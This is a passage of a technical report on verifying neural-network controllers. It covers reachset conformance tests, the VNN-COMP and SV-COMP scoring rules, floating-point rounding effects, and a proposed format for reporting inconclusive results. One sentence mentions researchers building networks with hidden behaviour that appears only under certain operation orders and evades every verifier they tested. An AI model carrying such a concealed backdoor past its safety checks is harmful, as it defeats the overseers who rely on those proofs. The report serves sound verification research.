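Tang and Althoff's *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) also adds uncertainty to the switches between modes for robots that touch objects. To test an existing model, an engineer only has to record runs and check whether any measurement falls outside the model's reachable set.

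Over-approximation error can make this check pass when it should fail. Suppose a model's output ranges over [0, 1], but a loose tool computes [0, 2]. A measurement of 1.5 passes, although the model can't produce it. Later, a more precise tool computes [0, 1.1] and proves that the model's output stays below 1.2, even though the real system has already reached 1.5. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* therefore requires the safety proof to use the same algorithm as the conformance test, or one that over-approximates more. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, avoid this restriction by checking measurements against a set inside the model's exact reachable set.

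#### A brake on a test bench

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues applied the procedure to a real car brake. They made eight 1.5-second recordings of braking from 100 km/h, with the brake cold, hot, wet or corroded. They fitted six bounds to six of the recordings, and the resulting sets also enclosed the other two. This was a fairly mild test, because both held-out recordings came from dry, uncorroded brakes, while the six used for fitting included the harsher conditions.

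They then doubled a gain in the pressure controller and recorded another run. The pressure now rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the old model's reachable set did not contain all of the recording. A safety proof based on that model would no longer have applied to the brake, although only the software had changed. To enclose the new run, the researchers had to raise the bound on one unknown in the pressure equation from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque offset from 0.27 to 0.73.

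#### Why recordings cannot establish conformance

One measurement outside the set refutes conformance. No number of measurements inside it can prove conformance, because the definition also covers runs that nobody has recorded. What recordings can support is a probability. If someone fits p bounds to n recordings, a new run stays inside the sets with an expected probability of at least

1 − p/(n + 1).

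For the brake, with six bounds and six recordings, this guarantees only 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 119 recordings, and Lützow, Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that they have far too few for a useful guarantee. For a simulated pendulum with five bounds, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff calculate that 500 recordings guarantee 95 per cent coverage with a confidence above 99.9999 per cent. Guaranteeing 98 per cent coverage takes about 1,160 recordings.

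They also fitted models to 200 half-second recordings from a KUKA industrial robot, and the models covered about 98 per cent of unseen recordings. At that rate, an hour of operation would contain about 144 half-second stretches that leave the computed sets. Most of them might be harmless, but a safety proof would not cover them. The guarantee also assumes that new runs take place under the same conditions as the recordings, and oily wheels or a new controller gain would change those conditions.

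#### Conformance does not confirm an alarm

A model in which anything can happen is conformant with every system, and its reachable set overlaps every unsafe region. Conformance rules out reachable sets that are too small, so it supports proofs of safety, but it does not show that the system can enter any given state in the set.

The brake model has this weakness in a milder form. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each recording, one parameter of the pressure response ranged from 2.2 to 4.1. The conformant model covers all the conditions together and gives nearly the same sets for each. If its set for a warm, dry brake overlapped an unsafe region, the overlap might consist of behaviour that only a cold or wet brake shows.

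Joining separately fitted parts widens the sets further. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that connecting conformant models of the parts gives a conformant model of the whole. But when they connected a pressure model to a friction model, the predicted torque range was wider than with a single model fitted to both parts. They leave using correlations between the parts' errors to future work.

Reachset conformance also concerns single moments, whereas a witness is a whole run. In an example from Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, one unknown nudge moves a resting pendulum to angle a or −a, and the pendulum has the same angle at the next step. The reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps, so a jump from a to −a fits the sets although no run contains it. *Trace conformance*, a stricter condition, requires the model to reproduce whole runs. In tests by the same researchers, models fitted only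 for reachset conformance reproduced none of the unseen runs in full. Even trace conformance guarantees only that the model includes the system's runs, but confirming a danger requires showing that the system can follow the model's unsafe run.

### What it takes to call the real system unsafe

The most direct evidence that the real system is unsafe is a witness reproduced on the system itself. A tester can put the robot at the witness's starting state, with a foam block in place of the obstacle, and see whether it hits the block. If it does, and the starting state and disturbances are ones that occur in use, the system is unsafe, however wide the model's uncertainty sets were. Feeding the taxiing controller errors that its camera never makes would only repeat the model's unrealistic assumption.

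Some witnesses need less of this scrutiny. The ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found involve no sensor errors or disturbances, so overly wide error bounds cannot explain them.

Engineers cannot safely reproduce a collision with two real aircraft, so they would have to validate the model for that particular run instead. This would mean recording the same manoeuvre at a safe distance from other traffic and checking that the recording differs from the model's prediction by less than the witness's depth inside the unsafe set. A validated simulation is not enough, because it bounds the numerical error but does not test whether the equations describe the aircraft.

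In the VerticalCAS example, the witness at −22.5 ft/s gets 2.3 feet inside the 100-foot limit. At −28.5 ft/s, the same calculation with the gentlest acceleration gives a gap of 79.4 feet, which is 20.6 feet inside. If test flights showed that the model's predicted gap could be wrong by 5 feet, the first witness would not prove that the real aircraft breaks the competition's vertical limit, but the second still would.

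If the real system does not follow the witness into the unsafe set, that witness does not show that the system is unsafe, but another run may still be dangerous. The recording then shows where the system departed from the model, and therefore which assumption to correct before running the verifier again.

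## How should a verifier report a result that proves neither safety nor danger?

The verifier should report "inconclusive" or "unknown", and most tools already have such a label. But a tool can give the same label after crashing at two seconds or after proving safety for nine-tenths of the starting states. Readers need to know what happened in the run, where the computed set overlaps the unsafe set, and how thoroughly anyone has searched for an actual trajectory that enters the unsafe set.

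### What competitions reward

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify standalone neural networks, without modeling a robot or aircraft that the network might control. Each test case combines a network, a property and a time limit. Under the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid witness and loses 150 for a wrong answer. It scores zero for "unknown", a timeout or a crash.

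The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that makes the network break the property. A tool that mistakes an overlap for a violation can't do this. For example, the interval bound [0, 2] for the |x| network overlaps the unsafe outputs above 1.5, but no input produces such an output, so a tool that reported a violation would lose 150 points.

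The penalty also discourages guessing. A guess that is right with probability p gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 93.75 per cent. At 90 per cent, a guess loses 6 points on average, so "unknown" is the better answer. At 99 per cent, it gains 8.4 points on average, so a tool without a proof still scores higher by guessing than by answering "unknown".

A tool can guess "holds" more easily, because that answer needs no evidence. The organisers count it as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid witness. SobolBox searches for the largest and smallest outputs by sampling and optimisation, and answers "holds" if none of those it finds breaks the property. This under-approximation can't establish safety, and SobolBox's developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Under the stricter of two scorings in 2025, the organisers accepted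 1,122 "holds" answers from SobolBox and 1,074 from PyRAT, which uses over-approximations. NNV's developers also included a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so "holds" doesn't always mean that a tool has proved the property.

Test cases with known answers expose some of the bad guesses. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's problem sets, contains only networks with a violation that ordinary searches are likely to miss, so a verifier that answers "holds" on any of them probably has a bug. Another set encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, and only half of the puzzles have a solution.

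*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same points for the latest round. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 test cases in the main track. The organisers counted one of the other 209 as a wrong answer. The summary tables don't divide the remaining 208 into unknowns, timeouts and crashes, which all score zero. A tool that proves a property for 99 per cent of the inputs also scores zero, so its developers gain nothing in the competition by reporting how far it got.

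Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, which includes reporting a violation without a valid witness. Agate, an early-stage tool, gave 955 wrong answers. Its developer blames the poor result partly on a late bug that made its witnesses invalid. Many of the violations Agate reported may have been real, since α,β-CROWN found 1,182 in the same track, but the organisers had no valid evidence for them.

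### When rounding decides the verdict

Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so the order of operations can change a result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in a common number format with rounding downwards, because the format can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it comes out as 1. Different processors may add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

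In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found witnesses that broke the property on one computer but not when replayed on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, first accepting only witnesses that broke the property exactly on the organisers' computer, then also accepting those that missed by up to 10⁻⁶.

| Tool | "Holds" answers accepted: exact check | "Holds" answers accepted: 10⁻⁶ tolerance | Wrong answers: exact check | Wrong answers: 10⁻⁶ tolerance |
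|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox gave the same answers in both scorings, but its wrong answers rose by 382 and its accepted "holds" answers fell by 382. The tolerance must have turned accepted "holds" answers into wrong ones by letting witnesses from other tools count against them. The rise and fall are equal in every row. SobolBox probably lost the most because it bases its "holds" answers on samples, which can easily miss a rare or very slight violation.

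These figures don't show that all 382 answers were false. A witness that misses by less than 10⁻⁶ on the organisers' computer may be a real violation on another computer, or no violation at all. Suppose the specification forbids outputs of 1.0000005 or more from the |x| network with inputs from −1 to 1. The network's output never exceeds 1, so it is safe. But a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept x = 1 as a witness, because its output is only 0.0000005 below the forbidden range.

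SobolBox's overall score fell only from 593 to 529. Organisers scale the scores on each set of problems so that the best tool gets 100 points. Even on a set of 1,080 test cases, the size of the largest in 2026, 382 wrong answers would subtract more than 500 points. The published totals therefore imply that a tool's score on a set of problems cannot fall below zero, so once it reaches zero, further wrong answers don't lower it.

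For 2026, the organisers changed how they check witnesses:

- The input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output with fixed software versions.
- If the output breaks the property exactly, the witness earns full points and proves contrary "holds" answers wrong.
- If the output misses by up to 10⁻⁴, the witness still earns full points but does not count against "holds" answers from other tools.

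In the example, both tools would now earn 10 points for opposite answers. This is fair to their developers, who cannot control rounding on the organisers' computer, but an engineer still needs to know which answer applies to the network in use. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference output is also rounded, so borderline cases remain.

Rounding can also undermine a proof of safety. A verifier may correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic, but a real device rounds its calculations. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, such as a particular order of operations, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. That attack requires someone to tamper with the network, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) warns that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate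 many safety proofs. PyRAT's developers claim soundness under rounding only for analyses on an ordinary processor, so a report should also state the hardware used.

### Evidence for both answers

SV-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify ordinary computer programs, asks for evidence of safety as well as danger. Beyer and Strejček describe the process in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. A verifier that solves a task answers "true" if the program has the required property and "false" if it does not. In most categories, it must also supply a witness. A violation witness describes a faulty run, while a correctness witness contains facts that help another program repeat the proof. Separate programs called *validators* then try to confirm the witness.

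| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "True", correct | +2 |
| "True", but the program has the fault | −32 |
| "False", correct | +1 |
| "False", but the program is correct | −16 |

All other outcomes score zero. The penalty for a false alarm is half that for a wrong proof, but each is 16 times the reward for the corresponding correct answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is more than 94 per cent likely to be right, almost the same threshold as in VNN-COMP. Each task comes with an expected answer, so the organisers can recognise a wrong proof even if no other tool finds the fault.

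If the answer is right but no validator confirms a required witness, the result is "correct-unconfirmed" and scores zero. Reachability tools could use a similar label, such as "violation found, not yet validated", when an ordinary simulation enters the unsafe set. Such a simulation is stronger evidence than an overlap, but weaker than a validated simulation.

The validators can also be wrong. In 2026 they examined 229,118 witnesses for C programs, and nobody knew in advance whether most of these were valid. The organisers scored the validators by a vote, which counted only if at least two validators reached a decision and at least 75 per cent of them agreed. Some categories, including memory safety and certain programs with decimal numbers, still have no usable format for correctness witnesses, so a "true" answer in them needs no confirmation.

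Checking a correctness witness should take less work than finding the proof. The organisers cut the time limit for this check from 15 minutes to 5, partly to encourage tools to write simpler witnesses. VNN-COMP has no such check, though Ladner and colleagues list independently checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it finished second in 2026. VNN-COMP's organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but this means only that no accepted witness contradicted its answers. A checkable proof would let users rely on a "holds" answer without trusting the program that produced it.

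### One label, several meanings

Commercial tools also have a third verdict. The network verification function in MathWorks' MATLAB can return "unproven". Polyspace, MathWorks' analyser for C and C++ programs, marks an operation orange if it can prove neither that the operation is safe nor that it fails.

The meaning of "unproven" depends on the verification method. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains that CROWN and its refinement α-CROWN are incomplete, so their bounds may stay too loose to decide. β-CROWN is complete for networks whose only nonlinear parts are piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, but it may need much more time and memory. An engineer who gets "unproven" from CROWN would normally try a tighter method. If β-CROWN runs out of time on a ReLU network, running it longer could still settle the question.

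The settings often contain the missing information. In the MathWorks example, the settings specify the method for computing bounds, whether the program may split the input set, and a search for violations with up to 10,000 restarts. A tool could print these details next to "unproven" with almost no extra work.

### Labels that mislead

The closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe marks results with a tick for "verified", a cross for "falsified" or a question mark for "unknown". Readers could easily misunderstand several entries in its 2026 results.

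In the attitude-control problem, a controller steers a rotating body that must avoid an unsafe set for three seconds. The results table for the tool immrax has a cross for this problem, but the text describes the property as verified. The cross fits a later passage, which names attitude control as a problem where immrax's assumption of continuous feedback can lead to a different outcome. The problem description may have added to the confusion, because it states that the system should not reach the unsafe set but then gives the aim as showing that the specification "does not hold".

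The evidence favours "verified" but isn't conclusive. The text describes a simulated run that breaks the specification for the single pendulum, which also has a cross, but it describes no such run for attitude control. If every cross required such a run, the authors would probably have noticed the contradiction before publication.

CORA's table has a tick for CartPole, although the proof covers only about 2.6 per cent of the starting set by volume. An asterisk follows the problem's name, but only the text explains the restriction. JuliaReach's table has a question mark for docking, although that proof covers 25 per cent. Anyone who counts ticks and question marks across the tables would therefore rank the smaller partial proof above the larger one.

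Running times can also mislead. JuliaReach's table lists 7.5 seconds beside the question mark for docking and 9.5 seconds beside the one for the quadrotor. These match the times the text gives for successful proofs on smaller starting sets, but a reader would assume they show how long JuliaReach ran on the full problems before stopping without a result.

### Should anyone use a system with an inconclusive result?

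A cautious rule is to treat every inconclusive result as "not cleared for use". This prevents a team from treating an unfinished proof as a finished one, without implying that the system is dangerous.

This rule also rejects some safe systems. A company that used only JuliaReach would have held back the obstacle-avoiding robot with its standard controller, even though CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it safe. Rejecting a safe system can lead to delays, needless redesign and continued use of whatever the new system was meant to replace. If the older system is more dangerous, holding back the new one could cause harm.

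False alarms can also cause problems during operation. Clavière and colleagues proposed switching to a backup controller in the 9.7 per cent of starting states that they left unproved. If encounters were spread evenly over all starting states, the aircraft would switch in 97 of every 1,000 encounters. If a collision were possible in only 10 of those, the other 87 switches would be needless. Whether needless switches matter depends on what the backup controller does. A slightly wider turn would do little harm, but a sharp manoeuvre in busy airspace could create a new danger.

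A simple calculation shows when caution is worth its price. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, H the harm from using it if it is, and L the loss from rejecting it if it is safe. Rejecting the system is better on average if

p·H > (1 − p)·L.

If the harm is 1,000 times the loss, rejection is better whenever p is above about 0.1 per cent. If the two are equal, as they might be for a toy robot among foam blocks, rejection is better only when p is above 50 per cent. The same verification result can therefore justify different decisions. Since p is usually unknown, a team may have to base its decision on the whole range of values it considers plausible.

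The rule can also discourage verification. If an inconclusive result blocks a system but having no result does not, a team can avoid the block by never running a verifier. A fair rule would treat both cases as "no proof of safety" and require the same further evidence.

A team also has options between full use and rejection. It can try another tool, split the starting set further, or restrict use to the starts that a tool has proved safe. JuliaReach's partial proof could support docking at low initial speeds if something reliably prevents faster starts and the model describes the real spacecraft well enough. The team has these options only if the report states which starts the proof covers.

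### What a report should contain

The following items form a proposed standard based on the problems above. Most have some basis in current practice, but no competition described here requires all of them.

| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Safe, unsafe or inconclusive, and why the analysis stopped | Three verdicts are established practice. The reason for stopping is an addition. |
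| Evidence | A proof, a validated witness, an unvalidated run or only an overlap | Witnesses are established practice for violations. SV-COMP also asks for them in many proofs of safety. |
| Share proved | The exact starts that the proof covers, and their share of the volume | Some developers report the smaller set. Stating its share is an addition. |
| Overlap | The first time at which it occurs, the variables involved and the starting pieces that lead to it | Mostly an addition. Clavière and colleagues mapped unproved starts by direction. |
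| Searches | The method, the number of runs and the closest approach to the unsafe set | Developers often mention simulations. Reporting their number and closest approach is an addition. |
| Model | Starting set, disturbances, controller timing and anything that the tool simplified | Established practice, though often only in the text. |
| Numerical guarantees | Whether the result covers rounding in the verifier and in the device that runs the network | Some tools state this. VNN-COMP also fixes the software that checks witnesses. |

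If a verifier proves safety for only some of the initial states, the report should give their share of the total volume and describe which states they are. "25 per cent" could mean the slowest quarter of the initial states, the nearest quarter or scattered pieces, and these results would have very different uses.

Reporting when and where the overlap occurs helps the next person choose a method, although it doesn't establish whether the system can actually reach the unsafe region. If the overlap first appears after many control steps, bounding several steps together may help. If it comes from a few pieces of the starting set, the verifier can split those pieces further, and a search for witnesses can begin there.

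Reporting how close the system came to the unsafe region is more informative than reporting only "no violation found". In a search of 5,000 runs, the closest might stay 10 metres from an obstacle or pass within 1 centimetre of it. Neither distance proves safety, but a 1-centimetre miss suggests a promising place to search next.

### A report on the docking problem

The following report on the spacecraft docking problem uses Sasaki and colleagues' results. "Not published" marks information missing from their account of the problem.

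| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Inconclusive for the full starting set. CORA and JuliaReach were not precise enough to prove the property. |
| Property | For 40 seconds, the speed must not exceed 0.2 + 0.002054·d, where d is the distance between the spacecraft. |
| Evidence | JuliaReach proved the property for a smaller starting set. There is no witness. |
| Share proved | Both position coordinates from 70 to 106 and both velocity components from −0.14 to 0.14. This is 25 per cent of the volume. Every start with a component beyond ±0.14 remains open. |
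| Overlap | CORA's computed set grows very rapidly over time. The time and states of the first overlap are not published. |
| Searches | Simulations by the developers of CORA and JuliaReach suggested that the controller is safe. The number of runs and the closest approach to the limit are not published. |
| Model | Motion in a plane, with simplified linear equations, a constant mass of 12 kg and a new command every second. The controller receives the exact position and velocity, and there are no disturbances. |
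| Numerical guarantees | JuliaReach's analysis of the motion uses interval arithmetic. Whether the result covers rounding in the network is not published. |

A search could begin with the start in the table that has the least room below the speed limit, and with others close to it. At that start, both position coordinates are 70 and both velocity components have a magnitude of 0.28. If both components point towards the other spacecraft, the limit falls as the distance shrinks. Under the model's equations, a spacecraft that coasted without thrust would break the limit after about 11 seconds, so the controller has to brake early.

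If a validated simulation from this start stays below the limit, it rules out this start as a counterexample, but the verdict remains inconclusive. If the simulation exceeds the limit, the verdict changes to "unsafe". JuliaReach's partial proof would remain valid either way.

The wording around such a table matters because readers may remember only one sentence of it. These suggestions follow from the logic of over-approximation and are not an established style guide:

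| Avoid | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The controller failed verification." | "CORA and JuliaReach could not decide whether the controller is safe." | "Failed" suggests that the tools found a violation. |
| "The spacecraft can exceed the speed limit." | "The computed set includes speeds above the limit, but nobody has found a run that reaches them." | Only a witness, or a proof that one exists, supports the first sentence. |
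| "Simulations show that the controller is safe." | "None of the simulated runs broke the limit", with the number of runs. | Simulations cover only some of the permitted runs. |
| "The controller is 25 per cent safe." | "The proof covers 25 per cent of the starting set by volume." | The share is not a probability, and the open starts may be safe as well. |
| "Verified", with an asterisk | "Verified for velocity components of up to 0.14" | Readers may copy the word without its footnote. |
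| "This is probably a false alarm." | "Nobody has shown whether the overlap is real." | No reliable false-alarm rate exists for this problem. |
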